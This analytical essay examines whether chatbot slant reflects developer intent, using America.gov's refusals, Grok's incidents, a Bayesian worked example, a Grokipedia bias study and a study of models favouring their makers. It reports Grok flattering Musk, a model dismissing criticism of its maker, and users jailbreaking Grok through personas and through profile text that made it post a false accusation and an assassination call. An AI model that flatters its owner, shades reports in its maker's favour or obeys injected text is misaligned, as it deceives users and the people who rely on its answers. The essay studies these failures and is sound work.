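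### Which answers get corrected

What a developer chooses to repair can reveal more about its priorities than how quickly it makes the repair. Every company removes praise of Hitler, but fewer would change an answer merely because the owner disliked it, as happened when Elon Musk objected to Grok's answer about the greatest threat to Western civilization. That answer was debatable but not a malfunction, so the correction is evidence of what Musk wanted.

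A less clear case is America.gov, a US government website that Donald Trump launched on September 29, 2026. Its chatbot uses official sources to answer questions. TheWrap's *Trump’s New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election* reports that it uses technology from Gemini and Grok. When users asked who had won in 2020, the chatbot named Joe Biden and cited the National Archives' count of 306 electoral votes to 232. It also told reporters that the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, and that burning fossil fuels is the main cause of recent warming.

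According to Weissert's *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (2026), the chatbot's answers began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch. It said it couldn't answer "political questions", and gave the same reply when reporters asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies. The next day, it answered a question about election fraud with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections", according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

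But the chatbot kept answering some users. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, reports that she got a refusal at about 9:15 that morning, while a colleague in Arkansas still got the answer that Biden had won. By the time she published her article, she was getting the original answers again. Reports also conflict about how the chatbot responded to Trump's claim that he inherited the worst inflation ever. The Straits Times found it still rejecting the claim on September 30. The New Republic's *Trump Reprograms Government AI Chatbot to Stop Fact-Checking His Lies* relays a post by Daniel Dale of CNN, who got a refusal on the same day.

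The White House said only that the site would "continue to be updated" to give Americans accurate and reliable information, and NDTV's *US Government's New AI Chatbot Pulls Back From Debunking Trump* reports that the official didn't elaborate. The General Services Administration, which hosts the site, had not answered Lotz's questions about its restrictions when she published. Mary Bati of the National Design Studio, the government team that launched the site, said in a later interview that the chatbot was constantly iterating, according to FedScoop's *Next up for America.gov?*, but that is compatible with almost any explanation.

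David Nesting, a former federal technology official, gave Lotz some innocent explanations. A question about an election may be close to the line between factual and political, so that the model classifies it one way or the other by chance. Gemini and Grok may treat it differently. The site also stores some answers for up to two hours, so some users may have seen old ones. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an independent foundation for evaluating AI, agreed that chance could be the cause, but said the restrictions might also reflect what the president or his party wants.

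Nesting's suggestions explain well why two people got different answers on the same morning. They explain less well why the chatbot answered questions about elections, Medicaid and foreign aid on Tuesday but refused them on Wednesday, each time with the phrase "I do not provide political commentary". The simplest explanation for this change is a new or stricter instruction, with stored answers and chance accounting for the exceptions.

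Even so, the motive is unproven. The headlines in Fortune and The New Republic blame the White House and Trump, but neither article shows who ordered a change or why. Civil servants under any president might want to keep a website for passports and benefits out of election disputes. That motive fits the refusals about 2020 better than the one about Medicaid, because information about how laws affect benefits is close to what the site is for. The chatbot had first cited an official estimate that 10.4 million people would lose health insurance by 2034 under Trump's budget law, and then declined to estimate how legislation would affect benefits.

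To test whether the chatbot avoids politics in general or favors Trump, a tester could ask who won in 2020 and who won in 2024, many times each, from several places. If the chatbot refused both questions equally often, the rule would be about politics in general. If it named Trump as the winner in 2024 but declined to name Biden for 2020, the difference would need explaining. The reporters' questions can't distinguish between these possibilities because most of them had true answers that embarrass Trump.

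The policy scholar Don Moynihan tried the site about a week after the launch. He writes in *America.gov* that the chatbot was basically reliable, though it would not comment on some political matters, and that he saw no sign of it repeating Trump's talking points. He was more worried about the official web pages it draws on, which the administration can rewrite. The political scientist Dan Drezner asked it whether vaccines cause autism and got no useful answer, which Moynihan blames on changes in what the government's health agency publishes. Officials can change the chatbot's answers by altering those pages, without touching its prompt.

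## How much one incident, or several, should change a judgment of intent

Grok embarrassed xAI at least five times in 2025. It ignored sources critical of Musk and Trump, brought up South Africa unasked, praised Hitler, searched for Musk's opinions and, in November, began to flatter him. Repeated failures are much stronger evidence that the company wasn't checking its work than that somebody there wanted a slanted chatbot. They do support the second conclusion, but many people took them as proof of it.

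### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an observer is judging a company whose chatbot answers political questions. The company may want a slant that suits its owner, may not want a slant but neglect its checks, or may be careful. Before anything goes wrong, the observer assigns these cases probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 (all numbers here are invented). The observer also estimates that the chance of the chatbot causing a scandal within a year by favouring the owner is 0.5 if the company wants the slant, 0.3 if it neglects its checks and 0.05 if it is careful.

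After a scandal, the observer applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, and multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the scandal under that hypothesis. The products are 0.10, 0.12 and 0.02. Dividing each by their total, 0.24, makes them add up to 1 again. The observer repeats this after a second scandal of the same kind, and again after an error that embarrasses the owner. For that last error the chances are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.05, because a company that slants its chatbot to please the owner will try hard to avoid embarrassing him, while neglect produces both errors that favor him and errors that don't.

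| | Wants the slant | Neglects its checks | Careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| After one scandal in the owner's favour | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| After a second | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| After an error that embarrasses the owner | 0.32 | 0.68 | under 0.01 |

A *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. A scandal in the owner's favour is six times as probable from a neglectful company as from a careful one, so the first scandal nearly rules out care. But it is only about 1.7 times as probable from a company that wants the slant as from a neglectful one. The direction of the errors therefore shifts the judgment of intent slowly, and one error in the other direction can undo the effect of two scandals. The observer initially thought intent 0.5 times as probable as neglect. After two scandals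 and one error in the other direction, that figure is 0.46, although the observer is now nearly certain that the company isn't careful.

People who begin with different suspicions can stay far apart on intent even when they see the same evidence and reason correctly. An observer who starts at 0.5 for intent and 0.25 for each of the other explanations ends at 0.65 for intent, while the first observer ends at 0.32.

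### Why real incidents are weaker evidence

People mostly hear about a chatbot's answers when the answers are shocking. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied a random sample of 169,137 exchanges on X from March to May 2025 in which users called on Grok. About 38 percent, or some 64,000, concerned politics, and most of Grok's replies reached only small audiences. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, collected 182,707 threads from March to early October 2025. Grok's replies averaged about 39 likes, compared with about 55 for human users' replies. A reply that millions of people see is therefore very unusual.

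Grok has given so many answers that anyone can compile a one-sided list, whether of answers that favour Musk or of "woke" ones. It also answers in public, whereas most chatbots answer in private, so outsiders would catch more of its failures even if it failed no more often than its competitors. Andrew Critch, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called Grok in some ways "the most collectively-supervised AI on the planet".

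Random sampling helps, but it can miss important failures. Bobek and colleagues excluded exchanges in which a post was no longer available, for instance because it had been deleted. Their sampling period included May 14, when Grok fixated on South Africa, and many of those replies were deleted.

Users also provoke chatbots on purpose. Mowshowitz wrote that the examples in his own article were "very obviously" cherry-picked and somewhat engineered. He thought it fair to judge a product that people treat as an authority by such examples, though he granted that users get unlimited attempts. Migliarini and colleagues found that users got past Grok's limits without technical tricks, by getting it to adopt a persona or copy their tone. Bobek and colleagues classed only 0.4 percent of the prompts in their sample as harassment, but that was nearly 700 prompts, more than enough to cause a scandal.

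If users can get a shocking answer out of almost any chatbot, the chances of a scandal in the example should be much closer together, say 0.8 under intent, 0.7 under neglect and 0.6 under care. After one scandal, the observer would then put the probability of intent at 0.24, neglect at 0.41 and care at 0.35, close to where they started.

The scandals in the example are also assumed to be independent, but one fault can cause several. According to xAI, the February and May edits both reached users because somebody could change the prompt without approval. A company with that gap could have a second bad edit whether or not it wanted the slant, so the second edit strengthens the case for neglect considerably but the case for intent only slightly.

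### What the company's own explanation adds

A company would usually deny wanting the slant, whether or not it did. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that after one scandal a company that wanted the slant would blame a setting 80 percent of the time, and the other two kinds of company would do so 90 percent of the time. Hearing that explanation would lower the probability of intent only from 0.42 to 0.39, so an observer could ignore it with little error.

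An explanation counts for more if it includes details that outsiders could use to refute it, because a guilty company would rather withhold them. In July 2025 xAI published the instructions that it said had returned by accident, which gave outsiders something to test. Musk's explanation of Grok's flattery that November included nothing that anyone could check.

### Errors in Musk's favour

After the Hitler posts, Mowshowitz wrote that "Three (escalating) times is enemy action". He was alluding to Ian Fleming's novel *Goldfinger*, whose villain attributes his first meeting with James Bond to chance, the second to coincidence and the third to enemy action. In the invented example, three scandals in the owner's favour and none against him would raise the probability of intent to 70 percent. That justifies serious suspicion, but leaves a 30 percent chance that the company was only neglectful.

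Mowshowitz's conclusion was milder than his opening line. He described xAI's record as a pattern of "deeply irresponsible" failures, which is a charge of neglect. Anyone judging intent also has to decide which slant they are judging, since wanting Grok to be less "woke" doesn't mean wanting it to praise Hitler.

Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that in November 2025 Grok called Musk the "undisputed pinnacle of holistic fitness", fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein. When the journalist Jules Suzdaltsev asked it to name the greatest person in history, it chose Musk, according to MobileSyrup (2025). Many of the posts soon disappeared from X. Musk wrote that Grok had been "manipulated by adversarial prompting", meaning that users had worded their questions to make it misbehave.

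That explains some of the answers. 404 Media's *Elon Musk Could 'Drink Piss Better Than Any Human in History'* lists several that users probably sought for a laugh, such as a claim that Musk would have been a better pick than the quarterback Peyton Manning in the 1998 NFL draft. But The Daily Beast notes that many prompts were open-ended, and Suzdaltsev's question, as reported, didn't suggest a name. After Musk's post, another user asked how he compared with everyone else in the world, and Grok placed him among the top ten minds in history, alongside Leonardo da Vinci and Isaac Newton, The Independent reports. So even if users thought up the absurd contests, they don't seem to have told Grok who should win.

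Grok probably favored Musk. 404 Media wrote that it had "seemingly been reprogrammed" to treat him as superior to everyone, but the answers don't show that anyone ordered this. xAI said Grok 4 had searched for Musk's views in July to align itself with its owner, and a model that does this might also overrate him. If so, the searches and the flattery had the same cause and shouldn't count as separate signs of intent, although xAI had known about that cause for four months.

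It is also hard to tell whether the praise counts as favouring Musk or embarrassing him. It flattered him, but it also made people ridicule him, and someone who wanted to promote him would have wanted believable compliments. In the example's terms, the episode falls somewhere between a scandal in the owner's favour and an error that embarrasses him, so it should change an observer's judgment of intent less than critics assumed.

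### Answers that went against Musk

Grok has often given answers that its owner disliked. In January 2025 it told users that Musk was not a good person, citing misinformation and labour practices at his companies (Morris, 2025, *Is Elon Musk a good person?*). In February it said that Trump deserved the death penalty, until xAI added a prompt to stop such answers (The Decoder, 2025). Mowshowitz notes that even on the July weekend when Grok was attacking Democrats, it blamed Trump for gutting the National Weather Service and said that people had died as a result.

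These answers are evidence that nobody had full control over Grok's politics, but weaker evidence that nobody wanted it, because a company that tried and failed to change its chatbot would get the same answers. Musk evidently did want a chatbot with different politics. When the psychologist Jordan Peterson complained soon after Grok's launch that it was nearly as "woke" as ChatGPT, Musk blamed text from the internet and promised that "Grok will get better", according to The New Republic. He would say, though, that he was removing a bias that was already there.

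IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* reports that Grok's posts about Musk became more violent in August 2026, when it posted a false claim that he viewed child sexual abuse material and a call for his assassination. Users had found that Grok would repeat the text of their X profiles if they asked, so they filled the profiles with abuse. The posts soon disappeared, and some of the users lost their accounts. Grok itself used the phrase "prompt-injection glitch" when users asked it what had happened. Neither xAI nor Musk had made a formal statement, so there was no company explanation to assess.

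This episode provides almost no evidence about whether xAI rigs Grok in Musk's favour. Grok was copying text that users had written, and it could have done so whatever xAI wanted it to think of Musk. The episode was nearly as likely to happen if xAI rigs Grok as if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. It is modest evidence about how careful xAI was, but only modest because similar tricks have worked on other companies' models.

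Anyone who dismisses the August posts as the result of manipulation has to consider the same excuse for the November praise. But users in August supplied the insults word for word, while many users in November only asked a question, so the praise deserves more weight as a sign of how Grok leans.

### One sentence and 1,614 biographies

A systematic count can show a different pattern from what a striking example suggests. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) begins with a single sentence from Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI's model writes. The Wikipedia version is a neutral statement that Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed a law restricting abortion. The Grokipedia version describes him as "a longstanding pro-life advocate". A program that classifies political text rated it almost certain that the Grokipedia sentence's author supports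 conservatives and that the Wikipedia sentence's author doesn't.

Koch and Posztos then applied the program to the biographies of 1,614 Democratic and Republican politicians in both encyclopedias. About nine in ten Republicans, but only about half of Democrats, had a biography that read as more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. Among politicians who had served in Congress, the biographies' apparent slant rose with the conservatism of their voting records about twice as steeply on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. Very liberal Democrats' biographies read as further left on Grokipedia, and very conservative Republicans' as further right. Koch and Posztos suspect that the model writes about each politician in the voice of that person's supporters.

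The researchers also looked for favouritism toward Musk's allies. In races where his political action committee had spent at least $100,000, Republicans' biographies shifted to the right by 0.172 on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.156 for Republicans in similar races without his money. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size, though the groups had only 27 and 31 people.

The DeWine sentence would have been consistent with Musk promoting Republicans, but the full count mostly isn't. The count isn't perfectly balanced either, since Koch and Posztos estimate that even a politician in the exact middle of the voting scale shifts slightly to the right. The program also can't reliably distinguish a writer who shares a politician's views from one who only describes them.

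### Exchanging the companies

People tend to demand more or less proof depending on which company they are judging. One way to check for this is to swap the companies' names and ask whether the verdict would stay the same.

Musk took Gemini's pictures in February 2024 as proof of Google's "programming". After a senior Google executive phoned him and promised a fix, he wrote that "Time will tell". When Grok kept bringing up South Africa in May 2025, DiResta noted two days later that Musk had not acknowledged it, though he had been posting about South African politics. If Gemini had inserted a cause that Google's chief executive cared about into answers about baseball, and Google had blamed an unnamed person, Musk would have had to call that programming too by his 2024 standard. And if Grok had drawn Asian Nazi soldiers, as Gemini had, xAI would very likely have said that a well-meant correction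 had gone too far.

US Vice President JD Vance made a broader accusation in a speech at Samford University in Alabama on December 1, 2026. Cyprus Mail's *Vance lays out early 2028 pitch, signalling path beyond Trump* (2026) describes the speech as his clearest vision yet for a presidential campaign. He said that, "with the possible exception of Elon Musk", the creators of virtually every powerful model were extremely secular and progressive, and that without accountability they would "embed their worldview" in every answer. He urged Congress to pass free speech protections, according to The New Republic's *JD Vance Says Robots Are Threatening Free Speech in Bizarre Address*.

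Vance cited the makers' beliefs as evidence but no particular failure, at least in the passage his office posted. Beliefs justify a higher starting probability of intent, but they don't show that anybody acted on them. If beliefs were enough to prove intent, Musk's would be too, and he broadcasts his more than any other owner. Vance exempted Musk only from the description of the makers as secular and progressive. He didn't say that Musk keeps his politics out of Grok, but by leaving him out of the warning, he implied that only progressive views are a danger.

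A writer for The New Republic argued the reverse, that there was "zero evidence" the other companies were secretly putting their ideology into their products, while Musk was the one person who had "been caught" changing a chatbot's answers to match his beliefs. The writer added that OpenAI's president had given $12.5 million to Trump's super PAC, which counts against Vance's view of the industry.

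The argument about Musk is strong because it relies on his own words, above all his promise to fix Grok's answer about the greatest threat to Western civilization. That one promise is better evidence of intent than the Hitler posts. A similar promise from Google's chief executive about Gemini should count equally against Google.

"Zero evidence" is too strong for the other companies, though. Google did choose to vary the people in Gemini's pictures, even if it didn't intend the historical errors. The same article quotes Meta's 2025 statement that all leading models had historically leaned left because of the training data available on the internet. Such a lean is evidence of something, and only its cause is disputed.

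The writer treats an older case less even-handedly. In 2018 Trump accused Twitter of hiding prominent Republicans, and the company fixed a search bug that had kept about 600,000 accounts out of its suggestions. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, conceded to Congress that the bug's effect on the two parties "was not impartial". The article presents Trump's accusation as part of a long campaign of unfounded complaints about bias. If a bug on Musk's X hid more Democrats than Republicans today, the writer would probably be less ready to accept a bug as the explanation.

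Fair-minded people can start with different suspicions of Musk and Google, since Musk has said much more about the politics he wants. But they have to give the same kind of incident the same likelihood ratio at either company. It would be inconsistent to treat a slanted answer from Gemini as strong evidence of intent and a similar answer from Grok as noise.

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) ran a test close to swapping one company for another. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 models, three from each company, to discuss them. Other models then scored how favourable each answer was. After adjusting for some models being more favourable in general and some stories being less damning, Finke and Casper measured how much more favourable each company's models were to that company than to the others. On their scale, 0 means equal treatment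 and 1 means complete favouritism.

xAI's models scored 0.148, DeepSeek's 0.082, Anthropic's 0.047 and OpenAI's 0.036. Finke and Casper found no such favouritism in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. In an example that they picked for being unusually favourable, Grok 4.3 read a blog post about Grok's searches for Musk's opinions. It dismissed the searches as a "transient reasoning quirk" and advised the user to change nothing.

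The result supports critics of xAI, since its models were about three times as partial as Anthropic's and four times as partial as OpenAI's. But it also shows that models from companies without an owner like Musk can favour their makers. Finke and Casper suggest that a company may intend this bias or cause it by accident, for example by training on its own employees' writing, or that the model may develop it by itself. Their data can't separate these explanations. The scores also measure loyalty to a company, not to a political party, and some of the models may have recognised that they were being tested.

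Proof of intent may soon matter in law as well. According to The New Republic, the US Federal Trade Commission proposed in July 2026 that AI companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort outputs "to achieve undisclosed ideological objectives". Under that wording, a regulator would have to prove what the company was trying to achieve. An executive's order to change an answer could be enough evidence, but a list of viral answers rarely would be.
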